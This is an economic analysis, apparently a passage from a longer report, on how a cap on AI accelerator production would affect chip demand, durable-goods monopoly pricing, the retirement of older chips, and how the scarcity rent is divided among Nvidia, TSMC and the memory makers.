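People who expect demand to be inelastic usually point to how much buyers have already committed. SK Hynix's long-term supply agreements with 14 major customers, some lasting five years, cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. In *There's not enough AI*, Tunguz quotes Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, calling the demand the company already has for 2028 "striking".

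A commitment to buy a set number of chips makes demand inelastic, but a commitment to spend a set amount of money does so only partly. If a cloud company's budget for data centres is fixed, its elasticity of demand for computing is one. If chips account for 60 per cent of data-centre costs and the elasticity of substitution between chips and other inputs is 0.2, the elasticity of demand for chips is 0.68, because when chip prices rise, some of the money for buildings and power goes on chips instead. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* reports that the investment bank Bernstein considered the opposite case, in which chips are cheaper, and found that with chip margins of about 50 per cent, far below Nvidia's, the same capital would buy nearly 19 per cent more racks.

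Competition among AI companies is the other common argument that they would keep buying chips as prices rise. A company that fears falling behind will pay a lot for chips, but a cap leaves its rivals with fewer chips too. In the simplest economic model of a contest, each competitor's chance of winning equals its share of the total computing. Two companies competing for a prize worth $100 billion would then each spend $25 billion on computing whatever its price, which is again an elasticity of one. So competition supports high spending on chips, but not unlimited increases in spending as chips get scarcer.

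The main reason to expect buyers to cut back more is that they are running short of cash. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* shows that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle is on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Many smaller buyers already depend on credit. Nvidia listed $32 billion in agreements with specialist cloud companies that still had to secure financing, and had promised to cover up to $118 billion if customers or their partners failed to pay. If higher chip prices made lenders doubt that data centres would earn their money back, some buyers would have to cut their total spending. SK Hynix has answered such doubts by pointing to cloud revenue growing by 30 to 80 per cent a year.

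For chip producers, the Jevons argument also counts against a cap. If cheaper computing increases total spending on it, more expensive computing reduces that spending. Chip executives who believe this holds in the long run should be wary of a lasting cap.

### The range against the profit threshold

The table applies the formula with chips at 60 per cent of cost. The higher substitution figure shows what might happen after operators have had years to adapt. The results are this report's own calculations.

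| Elasticity for computing | Chips, substitution 0.2 | Chips, substitution 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| 1.1 | 0.74 | 1.06 |
| 1.5 | 0.98 | 1.30 |
| 2.0 | 1.28 | 1.60 |

A small cut in chip output raises total profit if the elasticity of demand for chips is below about 1.3, based on Nvidia's own margin, or perhaps 1.1 for the whole supply chain. In the short run, that elasticity is probably between 0.2 and 1, so a small cut would raise profit. With substitution at 0.2, it would lower profit only if the elasticity of demand for computing were above about 1.7. Of the token estimates, only the 1.9 for Terra is higher, and much of that probably reflects customers switching from other models. Over several years, the elasticity for chips is more like 0.5 to 1.6, so a cut could raise or lower profit.

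Deeper cuts raise the elasticity for chips and lower the threshold it is tested against. In the original example, where the elasticity for computing is 1.5, if a cap doubles the price of accelerators, chips make up about 72 per cent of the cost of computing. This raises the elasticity for chips from 0.98 to 1.14. The higher price also raises Nvidia's margin, which lowers the threshold from 1.33 to 1.14. At that point output is a little less than half its original level and profit is about 12 per cent higher than before the cap, but any further cut in output would reduce profit.

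## How chips already in use compete with new ones

An AI chip is a durable good that keeps supplying computing for years after it is sold, and its owner can rent out that computing in competition with newer chips. Oil burned last year, by contrast, does not compete with oil sold today. A cap would limit the number of new chips but would not remove those already in use.

Buyers also look ahead when they decide what to pay. Suppose a chip earns its owner $10,000 in its first year, after power and other running costs. If its earnings then fall by 18 per cent a year, it brings in about $38,700 over six years. If they hold steady, it brings in $60,000. A buyer who expected computing to stay scarce could therefore pay up to 55 per cent more for the same chip, even if this year's rent were no higher (own arithmetic, ignoring interest). The 18 per cent is realistic. It is the average yearly fall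 since 2020 in the rent for Nvidia's A100, according to Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*

### Coase's problem

The economist Ronald Coase argued in *Durability and Monopoly* (1972) that the only seller of a durable good can lose its monopoly profit because it competes with its own future sales. The company first charges a high price to the buyers willing to pay the most. Once they have bought, it can earn more by cutting the price for those who held back, and then by cutting it again. Buyers expect these cuts, so they wait. If the company can change its price quickly enough, the price falls almost at once to the cost of production.

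A monopolist that rents out its product avoids the problem because it still owns the old units and bears the loss when new ones reduce their value. If it sells the units, its customers bear that loss. Bulow (1986), in *An Economic Theory of Planned Obsolescence*, showed that a monopolist forced to sell will usually make goods that wear out too soon, so that fewer old units compete with new ones. Such a monopolist can also build a small factory, which stops it from flooding the market later.

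Bulow gives an example with two periods. A unit made in the first period lasts through the second, and the rent per period is $100 minus $1 for each unit in use. Each unit of factory capacity costs $20 and makes one unit per period at no further cost. The first and third rows below are his, and the other two are this report's own arithmetic.

| Monopolist | Output, period 1 | Output, period 2 | Profit |
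|---|---|---|---|
| Rents, factory of 40 | 40 | 10 | $4,100 |
| Sells, factory of 40 | 40 | 30 | $3,700 |
| Sells, factory of 28 | 28 | 28 | $3,920 |
| Sells, factory of 40, law limits period 2 to 10 | 40 | 10 | $4,100 |

With a factory of 40, the seller would make 30 more units in the second period, and first-period buyers would pay less because they expect those extra units. So the seller builds a factory of 28. A law that limited second-period output to 10 would let the seller earn the same profit as the renter, because buyers would believe the law.

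The seller gains because the limit tightens over time. A cap of 28 in both periods would not raise the seller's profit, since it already chose 28 on its own, and a lower cap in both periods would reduce its profit.

Chipmakers probably suffer less from this problem than Coase's argument implies, so a cap would do less to solve it. *Capacity Choice Counters the Coase Conjecture* (McAfee and Wiseman, 2008) showed that his prediction fails if adding production capacity costs anything at all, and chip factories cost a great deal. *Depreciation Erodes the Coase Conjecture* (Karp, 1995) found that a monopolist whose product wears out can keep some of its profit, though the outcome Coase predicted remains possible. *A Beautiful Theory Falls to Ugly Data* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, describes a new test using e-book prices that also contradicted his prediction.

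But several companies make accelerators, and none has much reason to protect the value of chips the others have sold. A law could restrain them all at once. Nvidia mostly sells its chips outright, although Observer reported that in some deals with specialist cloud companies it also collects a share of what they earn from renting the chips out. Google both sells its TPUs and rents out time on them, which puts it closer to Bulow's renter.

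### Keeping old chips longer

A cap also gives owners a reason to keep old chips in service. Suppose the industry sells 20 chips a year and each lasts five years, so 100 are in use. If a cap cuts sales to 15 a year and owners respond by keeping every chip for eight years, no chip retires for the first three years and the number in use climbs to 145. It then falls to 120, which is still more than before the cap (own arithmetic).

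If all chips were alike and demand stayed the same, the number in use could not reach 120. Owners keep chips longer because computing has become scarce, and with 120 in use it would be more plentiful than before. They would keep each chip for at most six years and eight months, which is long enough for 15 new chips a year to maintain a stock of 100.

Real chips improve, however, so a larger number of older chips can supply less computing than a smaller number of newer ones. The next table therefore gives the stock in units of the newest chip. An improvement of 40 per cent a year roughly matches the 30 per cent annual fall in the price of computing power that Astral Codex Ten reports. All figures are this report's own calculations.

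| Yearly improvement | 20 a year, five-year life | 15 a year, five-year life | 15 a year, eight-year life |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 75 | 120 |
| 20 per cent | 72 | 54 | 69 |
| 40 per cent | 57 | 43 | 49 |

At 40 per cent, the capped industry has a fifth more chips in use than an uncapped one, but 14 per cent less computing. Keeping chips in use for longer makes up for a little under half of the computing that the cap removes.

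As long as the cap is binding, producers still sell their full quota, but old chips hold down the price. This loss comes mainly from chips sold before the cap, because their buyers paid for five years of use and will get eight. Companies that buy chips after the cap expect eight years of use and will pay for all eight. The loss to producers therefore ends when the chips sold before the cap are retired.

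In a fast-growing market there are few old chips at first. Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose 110 per cent in the year to October 2026. If the number of chips sold doubles every year, the chips turning five this year equal about 3 per cent of this year's sales. Five years after annual sales were frozen, the chips turning five would equal a full year's sales (own arithmetic). Zeoli calculates that 61 per cent of chips are two years old or younger when the installed base grows by 50 per cent a year, against 33 per cent when it does not grow. Producers could therefore raise prices as soon as buyers believed the cap would hold, but would face most of the competition from old chips several years later.

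### If chips stop improving

Cloud companies seldom retire chips because they have broken. Google shut down its last P100s in September 2026, nine years after Nvidia launched them, and Microsoft retired its V100s after eight. According to Zeoli, both models still worked. On Delta, an American academic supercomputer, operators physically replaced 0.36 per cent of A100s and 0.82 per cent of H100s a year, though these rates are based on only six replaced chips.

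Companies replace working chips because newer ones do more with the same building and electricity supply. If chips improve by 40 per cent a year, a new one does the work of more than five that are five years old, so a data centre short of space or power gains a lot from replacing its old chips. If new chips were no better, it would gain almost nothing, and producers could sell only to customers who were expanding or whose chips had failed. At Delta's rate for H100s, the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count would need about 166,000 replacements a year (own arithmetic). The true number would be higher, since failures should become more common as chips age, but the market would still be small.

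The MIRI draft treaty's restrictions on chip research might slow the improvement of chips without stopping it. Under Article VIII of the draft (*If Anyone Builds It*), an international body would sort this research into a banned class and a controlled class, which could continue under monitoring.

Slower improvement would also keep chips in use longer, so the treaty would allow less output for replacing them. Under the growth forecast used earlier, the allowance would be little more than a third of current output if chips last four years, and less than a fifth if they last eight (own arithmetic).

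In return, producers would get a higher price per chip, because a chip that no newer model will outclass is worth more to its buyer ($60,000 rather than $38,700 in the example above). But they would sell far fewer chips, and the owners of chips already in use would gain the same increase in value without paying for it.

### Useful lives in the accounts

Company accounts give some idea of how long buyers expect to use their chips, because depreciation spreads a machine's cost over the years its owner expects to use it. The big cloud companies used to assume three or four years for servers and now assume five or six, according to *Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper, 2026).

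Large technology companies have changed their accounting estimates of how long their assets last, but not all in the same direction. In early 2025 Amazon shortened the assumed useful life of some of its equipment from six years to five, citing faster technological development, especially in AI, and took about $920 million in charges for equipment it retired early. At about the same time, Meta lengthened the assumed life of most of its servers to five and a half years, which added $2.59 billion to its 2025 profit, according to *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next* (Feeley, 2026). Microsoft's more recent change, from 15 years to 25, applies to offices and data-centre buildings, according to *Microsoft увеличила срок службы ЦОД до 25 лет* (ServerNews).

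The investor Michael Burry claimed in late 2025 that the largest technology companies were assuming overly long lives for their chips, and would understate depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Cooper is not persuaded, because companies with different replacement plans can reasonably assume different lives. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in November 2026 that software can keep old hardware productive for longer. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, objects that a chip that still runs can be obsolete if the same computing now costs much less to buy.

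Chipmakers' sales depend on when owners retire a chip, which may be well after they have written it off. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in October that Meta would probably keep using fully depreciated chips for a while. Zeoli reports that CoreWeave, a specialist cloud company, signed a contract in August to rent out A100s until 2029, nine years after the chip came out. If owners already keep chips for eight or nine years, a cap can extend that time by less than the stock example assumes.

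In November 2025 Kress told investors that Nvidia's software keeps its chips useful "well beyond their original estimated useful life", as Constellation Research reported in *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%*. A monopolist with no rivals would worry that long-lived chips would reduce its later sales. Bulow found that a company with rivals may prefer durable products, because its units already in use reduce demand for its rivals' products. Quotas would weaken that motive, since rivals could not sell more than their quotas allowed anyway.

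### What older chips rent for

The rent for an H100 fell for two years and then rose again. It was more than $8 an hour in the summer of 2023, and one-year contracts had dropped to $1.70 by October 2025. By March 2026 they were back up to $2.35, according to Zeoli's figures. In October the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz reported that H100 rents had risen 35 per cent since January and H200 rents 160 per cent, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than at the start of the year.

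On 17 November Kress said that customers renewing multiyear rentals of Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100 and H200, had agreed to pay up to twice their original rate. Twice is the top of the range, and Nvidia has an interest in showing that its products hold their value, but the market data also show that scarcity makes old chips more valuable, as it would under a cap. None of this is evidence that old chips took sales from Nvidia, which had more orders than it could fill.

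The most recent news on rents is mixed. In late November the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that Elon Musk's SpaceX had cut its asking price for small clusters of Blackwell chips, the generation after Hopper, from at least $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. Musk replied that rents were falling for clusters of fewer than about 5,000 chips but still rising for large ones suited to training, according to the Chinese news site IT之家 (*马斯克再谈 SpaceX 算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”*, 2026). If supply is starting to catch up, buyers have less reason to expect scarcity, so a cap that guaranteed scarcity would raise the price of a new chip by more than it would have a few months earlier.

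## Which stage of the supply chain collects the rent

A cap that raises the chip industry's total profit can still leave some chip companies worse off. If companies compete at every other stage of the supply chain, the whole scarcity rent goes to whoever holds the right to produce the capped chips.

On the earlier demand curve, P = 100 − Q, a government cap of 20 accelerators raises the price to 80. If each accelerator costs 20 to make, with 5 each for the processor, the memory, the packaging and the designer's own work, the rent is 60 per accelerator, or 1,200 in all.

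Now suppose the cap applies to memory, and the memory companies hold the quotas. A designer can sell an accelerator for 80 and spends 15 on everything except memory, so it will pay up to 65 for the memory. Designers bid against each other for the 20 available sets until the price reaches 65. The memory companies then earn 60 on each set, and everyone else only covers their costs. The table shows the results of applying the cap to each stage in turn. All calculations with this demand curve are this report's own.

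| What the law caps | Price of processor | Price of memory | Price of packaging | Price of accelerator | Who collects the 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers | 65 | 5 | 5 | 80 | Foundries |
| Memory stacks | 5 | 65 | 5 | 80 | Memory companies |
| Packaging | 5 | 5 | 65 | 80 | Packaging companies |
| Finished accelerators | 5 | 5 | 5 | 80 | Designers |
| Installation in data centres | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | Data-centre operators |

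In the last row, chipmakers collect none of the rent. If only 20 accelerators may go into data centres, designers compete to sell to the few operators with permits, and the price falls to cost. The operators pay 20 for computing that their customers value at 80. Several of the published plans would allow new chips only in declared or monitored data centres. If governments enforced a cap by limiting how many chips those data centres could hold, the rent would go to operators such as Microsoft and Amazon.

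Governments could also give the permits to companies other than the ones they inspect. If inspectors counted wafers at TSMC's plants but Nvidia and AMD held the permits, the chip designers would collect the rent. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose cutting off violators' access to lithography tools, a threat that only works on companies with factories, so their plan seems to favour foundries over designers.

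### Moving a rent that already exists

When one stage is already a bottleneck, a cap at another stage can take the rent away from the bottleneck stage. In the earlier bottleneck example, the industry could make only 30 accelerators, and a cap of 25 cut its total profit from 1,500 to 1,375. Suppose the bottleneck is memory and the memory companies collect the whole 1,500 before the cap. If the government gives designers the quotas for finished accelerators, the memory companies have more capacity than orders and compete until memory sells at cost. The designers then collect the whole 1,375, so they would have reason to support the cap even though it reduces the industry's total profit.

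Something similar happened to fish processors in Alaska. Thousands of boats used to land the halibut catch in a few fishing periods of a day or two each, and processors built plants large enough to handle the glut. In 1995 regulators introduced individual quotas for halibut and sablefish and gave them only to the fishing side. The halibut season stretched to eight months, so processors no longer needed much of their capacity, and they bid up the price of raw fish to keep their plants busy. *Testimony of Scott C. Matulich* (2002), given to Congress, reports that wholesale revenue from halibut nearly doubled, from $79.3 million to $155.5 million, while the established processors' margin over variable costs fell from $15.5 million to $6.8 million.

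The halibut catch grew by 19 per cent, and the price rose largely because more halibut was sold fresh instead of frozen, so halibut is evidence of how quotas divide profit, but not of the effects of scarcity. Sablefish is closer to a chip cap because its catch fell, by 41 per cent. The wholesale price rose by 46 per cent, but surviving processors kept only 6.9 per cent of that price after variable costs, down from 24.2 per cent. Matulich cautions that a before-and-after comparison doesn't prove that the quotas caused the change, and that his survey asked companies for cost data up to ten years old.

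Regulators can keep one stage from taking rent from another by giving each stage some of the quota. Schamp (2025), in *From Whales to Fish*, built a model of a fishery and tested it in an experiment with students playing fishers and processors. In both the model and the experiment, giving processors some of the fishing rights moved rent back to them, though mainly to those with low costs.

But if two stages each hold rights the other needs, they have to agree on a price. When American regulators planned quotas for both crab fishers and crab processors, they worried about how the quotas would change the two sides' bargaining power. The North Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Options for a System of Binding Arbitration* (2002) set out ways for an arbitrator to settle price disputes between them.

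### When two stages need each other

Chip companies can be in the same position without any quotas, because some of them have no good substitute for each other. Economists usually model such a negotiation with the Nash bargaining solution, named after the mathematician John Nash. Each company has a fallback, the profit it would earn if the talks failed. Nash's solution is the split that maximises the product of the two companies' gains over their fallbacks. When the companies can divide their joint profit freely, each one gets

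its fallback + ½ × (joint profit − both fallbacks)

The formula assumes both sides are equally patient and equally skilled at bargaining. The table shows how it divides the rent of 1,200 between one designer and one foundry.

| Situation | Designer's fallback | Foundry's fallback | Designer gets | Foundry gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither has an alternative | 0 | 0 | 600 | 600 |
| The designer could use a costlier foundry | 400 | 0 | 800 | 400 |
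| The foundry holds the quota and rival designers would pay 900 to use it | 0 | 900 | 150 | 1,050 |

In the first row, it makes no difference which company holds the quota. A designer with a permit for 20 accelerators still has to give the foundry half the rent, because no one else can make them. A quota is worth most to a company that could use it with a different partner.

Nvidia and TSMC's situation is close to the one in the first row. TSMC makes the great majority of the most advanced chips, and Nvidia had booked more than half of TSMC's projected CoWoS packaging output for 2026, according to *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a report from the think tank Institute for Progress. Neither company could easily replace the other.

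At present TSMC has a strong fallback in negotiations, because other customers want the same capacity. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in November 2025 that demand for its three-nanometre wafers was three times what it could supply. A cap on accelerators would weaken that fallback. SemiAnalysis, cited by IFP, estimates that AI chips will take 86 per cent of TSMC's three-nanometre output in 2027. If a cap halved the number of AI chips, it would free about three times the capacity that all other customers use (own arithmetic). Phone makers could absorb some of it, but probably not at today's prices. If Nvidia also held its own quota, TSMC could not replace Nvidia's orders by making more accelerators for AMD or Google.

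Nvidia is improving its alternatives to TSMC for packaging. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* reports an agreement worth nearly $3 billion with the packaging company Amkor, and billions more in investment at another packager, SPIL. According to IFP, Nvidia is also considering Intel's packaging for a future generation of chips. Amkor is only partly an alternative, because it uses packaging technology under an agreement with TSMC. Nvidia has no comparable alternatives for the wafers themselves.

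Memory has three suppliers and several large buyers, which complicates the bargaining. In the usual model, each supplier and buyer split the gain from their own deal while taking all the other deals as given, so a supplier's earnings depend on how much its customer would lose without that supplier. *"Nash-in-Nash" Bargaining* (Collard-Wexler, Gowrisankaran and Lee, 2019) provides a theoretical basis for this model.

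Suppose three memory companies can each supply enough memory for 10 accelerators, and a single designer buys from all of them. If the designer sells 30 accelerators, the joint profit is 1,500. If one memory company dropped out, the designer could sell only 20 and the profit would fall to 1,200. Each memory company therefore adds 300 to the profit and gets half of that, 150. If a cap then limits output to 20 finished accelerators, any two memory companies can supply all the memory needed, so the third adds nothing to the profit and none of them can demand a share.

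If the cap were on memory instead, with equal quotas adding up to 20, each memory company would earn about 156, barely more than the 150 it earned without a cap. The designer would still keep more than 700, because each memory company bargains alone and has no other customer. If the three could bargain together, they would earn a total of 600 instead of 467. The real memory companies are in a stronger bargaining position than this, because AMD, Google and others also buy from them.

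### How the unit counted changes what companies make

Companies would try to get more computing out of whichever unit the law counts. IFP's figures for two Nvidia chips show how much they could gain. The H200, released in 2024, performs 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and uses six stacks of high-bandwidth memory. The newer B200 performs about 4,500 trillion and uses eight.

| Unit the law counts | H200, computing per unit | B200, computing per unit | Gain from switching to the B200 |
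|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1,979 | 4,500 | 127 per cent |
| Memory stacks | 330 | 563 | 71 per cent |
| Computing power | Same | Same | None |

A switch to more powerful chips can also help suppliers. If a cap cut the number of chips by a fifth and the designer switched from H200s to B200s, the designer would need 7 per cent more memory stacks than before (own arithmetic). A memory company could therefore sell more under a cap on chips than without one, but not under a cap on stacks.

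Under a cap on wafers, TSMC would have reason to move its permitted output to its newest production process, which fits more transistors into the same area. Designers would compete to get the most computing out of each wafer. If one designer can turn a wafer into computing worth 80 and the next best can get only 70, the first can win the wafer by paying slightly more than 70 and keep almost 10. A foundry with a quota would therefore not collect the whole rent from a designer that was well ahead of its rivals.

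Measuring the cap in computing power would remove the advantage of larger chips, but designers would then look for improvements that the formula ignores, such as more memory or faster connections between chips. American export rules have included a limit of this kind since January 2026. Shipments of a permitted chip model to China may not exceed half the volume shipped to customers in the United States, measured by processing performance. This limit applies to each model separately, so it gives designers no reason to favour one model over another, whereas a cap on the world's total would.

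### Do old and new chips compete for the same memory?

The same export rules led to a dispute about how closely the production of different chips is linked. An exporter must certify that its sales to China will not delay orders from American customers or divert foundry capacity from them. IFP argues that making new H200s for China would almost certainly do so. Each H200 uses six memory stacks that could otherwise go into B200s. If the supply of those stacks is fixed, making 100,000 H200s displaces 75,000 B200s, and American customers lose 1.7 times as much computing as China gains.

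*Export Controls*, an article by the trade lawyer Thomas Howell for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), rejects this kind of argument. Howell compares Nvidia's H200 with its newest generation, Vera Rubin. TSMC makes the H200's processor on an older process, the two products use different versions of CoWoS, and Rubin uses a newer type of memory, HBM4. He concludes that there is "no practical way to shift production" between them and that Nvidia can make both.

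Howell is right that the finished parts aren't interchangeable, but they can still share factories. According to IFP, TSMC's advanced processes share 85 to 90 per cent of their tools, and SK Hynix and Micron use the same production process to make the memory chips for both generations of stacks. In March 2026 Nvidia reportedly moved production capacity from the H200 to Rubin, which would have been pointless if the two used separate supplies. Howell himself writes that Nvidia is prioritising capacity for its newer chips. He also leaves out the B200, for which IFP's case is strongest.

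IFP acknowledges, though, that its figure of 75,000 is a maximum. It assumes that nobody can make more of the older stacks and that memory is the bottleneck for B200 production. Switching factories between generations also takes time, and Samsung uses a different process for the memory chips in HBM4. Direct competition for finished stacks is becoming less important. In its third-quarter results, SK Hynix (2026) said it expected HBM4 to overtake the previous generation in shipments and revenue by the end of the year. CSIS may be close to right about the H200 and Rubin over a few months, but shared factories matter more over the several years that a cap would last.

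Under a cap, the most important alternative use of memory capacity would be outside AI. IFP reports that Nvidia was expected to cut production of some gaming chips by 30 to 40 per cent to free memory for AI chips, and that Micron could meet only half to two-thirds of its customers' demand for memory. If a cap on accelerators left memory companies with spare capacity, they could use much of it to make ordinary memory for computers and phones, a fallback that Alaska's fish processors lacked. This would become less profitable as they did more of it, because the extra supply would lower the price of ordinary memory too.

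### Contracts signed before a cap

Long-term contracts can override the division of rent described so far, because they set prices before anyone knows whether there will be a cap. Memory companies have recently signed many such contracts. In SK Hynix's agreements with its 14 long-term customers, the price follows the market within an agreed range. Samsung plans to put 60 to 70 per cent of its memory capacity under similar contracts, some with a minimum price, according to The Korea Herald's *Samsung, SK hynix expand binding memory supply deals amid prolonged shortage*.

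An upper limit on the price leaves part of the rent with the customer. Suppose the cap is on memory again, sets sell for 65, and designers have already signed contracts for half of the 20 sets at no more than 15 each. The memory companies would earn 10 on each set under contract and 60 on each of the others, or 700 in all. The designers with contracts would keep the other 500.

A minimum price works in the other direction, especially when the customer has to pay whether or not it takes delivery. Micron has signed 16 such "take-or-pay" agreements. Fourteen of them guarantee it about $100 billion in revenue, including $22 billion in deposits and other advance payments, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Pricing, profit and cycles*. Suppose designers hold all the quotas, which allow 20 accelerators, but had earlier agreed to buy 30 sets of memory at 15 or more each. They owe at least 450,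 though they can use only 20 sets. The memory companies spend 100 making those 20 sets and keep at least 350 of the rent.

Contracts also reduce how much a producer can sell at the scarcity price. If a memory company has promised 65 per cent of its capacity, the middle of Samsung's range, and a cap limits its output to 80 per cent of capacity, less than a fifth of its permitted output is uncommitted (own arithmetic). Customers without contracts would compete for that remainder and see the sharpest price increases. How soon contract prices rose would depend on the contract terms. 박 (2026), in *삼성·SK·마이크론의 '메모리 5년 계약' 시대의 다른 셈 법*, reports that the parties renegotiate prices every year or half-year, subject to minimum prices or limits on how far prices can move.

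Nvidia is the buyer in many such deals. In June 2026 it signed a multiyear agreement with SK Hynix to develop and supply memory (Shilov 2026, *Nvidia and SK hynix ink multi-year memory co-development and supply agreement*). By late July its commitments to buy memory had reached as much as $160 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion*. These commitments would protect Nvidia if a cap made memory scarce, but would burden it if the cap limited finished accelerators.

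The date of a cap would therefore matter a lot to Nvidia. Tom's Hardware reports that of the $390 billion Nvidia had committed to suppliers by October, $69 billion falls due by late January 2027, $203 billion in the following fiscal year, $92 billion in the year after that and $26 billion later. About 70 per cent of the total will have come due by early 2028, so a cap that began then would affect far fewer of today's commitments than one that began in 2027. But Nvidia will probably have signed new contracts by then, and if it expected a cap, it could ask for terms that release it from purchases the law makes useless. The memory companies' current contracts are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether they already include such terms.

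## Who earned what in the shortage of 2023 to 2026

AI chips have been scarce since 2023, first because TSMC could not package enough of them and later because memory ran short. Both shortages limited the number of AI chips that companies could make, as a cap would, though governments did not cause them. Company accounts from these years therefore give some idea of who can raise prices when supply is limited.

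| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | Q3 2025 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nvidia** revenue ($bn) | 27.0 | 60.9 | 130.5 | 57.0 | 115.8 |
| Operating profit ($bn) | 4.2 | 33.0 | 81.5 | 36.0 | 77.5 |
| Gross margin | 57% | 73% | 75% | 73% | 75% |
| Operating margin | 16% | 54% | 62% | 63% | 67% |
| **TSMC** revenue (NT$bn) | 2,264 | 2,162 | 2,894 | 990 | 1,494 |
| Operating profit (NT$bn) | 1,121 | 921 | 1,322 | 501 | 876 |
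| Gross margin | 60% | 54% | 56% | 60% | 66% |
| Operating margin | 50% | 43% | 46% | 51% | 59% |
| **SK Hynix** revenue (trillion won) | 44.6 | 32.8 | 66.2 | 24.4 | 104.6 |
| Operating profit (trillion won) | 6.8 | −7.7 | 23.5 | 11.4 | 83.3 |
| Operating margin | 15% | −24% | 35% | 47% | 80% |

The full-year figures are from the companies' annual results. The latest quarterly figures are from Nvidia and SK Hynix themselves and, for TSMC, from The Tribune's *TSMC Q3 (July- Sep) profit jumps 68.7% to USD 23.9 billion* (2026). Nvidia's financial year ends in late January, so its 2022 column runs to January 2023 and its third quarter ends in late October.

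Operating margin is the share of revenue left after production, research and overhead costs, so it is always lower than gross margin. SK Hynix's operating margin is 80 per cent and Nvidia's is 67 per cent. News reports often compare SK Hynix's figure with Nvidia's gross margin of 75 per cent instead. Net profit is a poor guide because investment gains and losses can distort it. SK Hynix's net profit fell by 58 per cent from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, while its operating profit rose by 38 per cent.

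### The packaging shortage

The owner of a bottleneck does not always collect the scarcity rent. In July 2023 TSMC told investors that it could not meet all its customers' demand for CoWoS packaging and would roughly double its capacity by the end of 2024. Yet its gross margin fell from 60 to 54 per cent in 2023 and recovered only to 56 per cent in 2024, while Nvidia's rose from 57 to 75 per cent.

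These figures exaggerate the contrast. Nvidia had a bad year in 2022, when it wrote off unsold chips, and its gross margin the year before was 65 per cent. Some of the later rise came from selling more data-centre chips and relatively fewer gaming cards. TSMC's fall in 2023 came mostly from weak sales of phones and PCs, which left some of its factories underused.

Packaging is also too small a business to move TSMC's overall margin much. Even in 2025 it brought in only slightly more than 10 per cent of the company's revenue, according to StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿* (2026). Packaging was TSMC's scarcest service, but the company's managers said in 2024 that it still earned a lower gross margin than TSMC as a whole.

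TSMC could probably have charged far more. Based on Epoch AI's cost estimates for the B200, if TSMC had tripled the $1,100 price of packaging and Nvidia had absorbed the whole increase, Nvidia's margin on the chip would have fallen from 80 to 73 per cent (own arithmetic). Nvidia would very likely have kept buying at that margin.

TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, has described the company's pricing as strategic, not opportunistic. This approach makes commercial sense because TSMC builds factories years before they fill up and relies on customers to commit their future designs to it. A customer that felt exploited during a shortage could design its next chip for Samsung or Intel. Huang's remark about "rough justice" also suggests that Nvidia and TSMC balance gains and losses over many deals, so TSMC may recover in wafer prices some of what it gives up on packaging.

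Access to scarce packaging was not enough to make a chip designer rich. AMD also used TSMC's packaging for its accelerators, and its operating margin was about 5 per cent in 2022 and 7 per cent in 2024. The comparison with Nvidia is rough, because AMD sold mostly ordinary processors and was still writing down the cost of an acquisition, but Nvidia's profits seem to have depended on customers wanting its chips in particular.

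Nvidia's gross margin then stopped rising, although chips stayed scarce. It was 74.6 per cent in the autumn of 2024 (Nvidia, 2025) and 74.8 per cent two years later. Over those two years, Nvidia's quarterly revenue grew from $35.1 billion to $115.8 billion and its operating profit from $21.9 billion to $77.5 billion. About 90 per cent of the extra profit came from higher sales and the rest from a wider operating margin (own arithmetic).

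Nvidia's sales have risen both because it sells more chips and because it charges more for each new generation. Colette Kress told investors in August 2026 that Nvidia could earn about $18 billion per gigawatt of data-centre capacity with its Hopper generation, $25 billion with Blackwell and $40 billion with Vera Rubin, according to FactSet's *NVIDIA Corp. (NVDA) Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). The Rubin figure covers more products, including processors and networking equipment, and the systems do far more work per gigawatt. Even so, Nvidia can raise what customers pay without raising the price of any existing chip, and it could keep doing so under a cap on the number of chips.

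### The memory shortage

Memory makers gained much more from their shortage. SK Hynix's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was more than four times its level a year earlier, while its operating costs rose by only 63 per cent. If the amount of memory it sold grew about as fast as its costs, its average price rose to roughly 2.6 times the earlier level. This estimate is crude because many of a memory maker's costs are fixed and the newest products cost more to make.

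Dividing revenue by operating costs puts the three companies on the same footing (own arithmetic).

| | Revenue per unit of cost, Q3 2025 | Q3 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2.7 | 3.0 | 11% |
| TSMC | 2.0 | 2.4 | 20% |
| SK Hynix | 1.9 | 4.9 | 163% |

The other memory makers gained too. In October Samsung Electronics forecast that its third-quarter operating profit would be more than 780 per cent higher than a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026). That figure covers the whole company, including phones and televisions, so its chip division's increase may differ.

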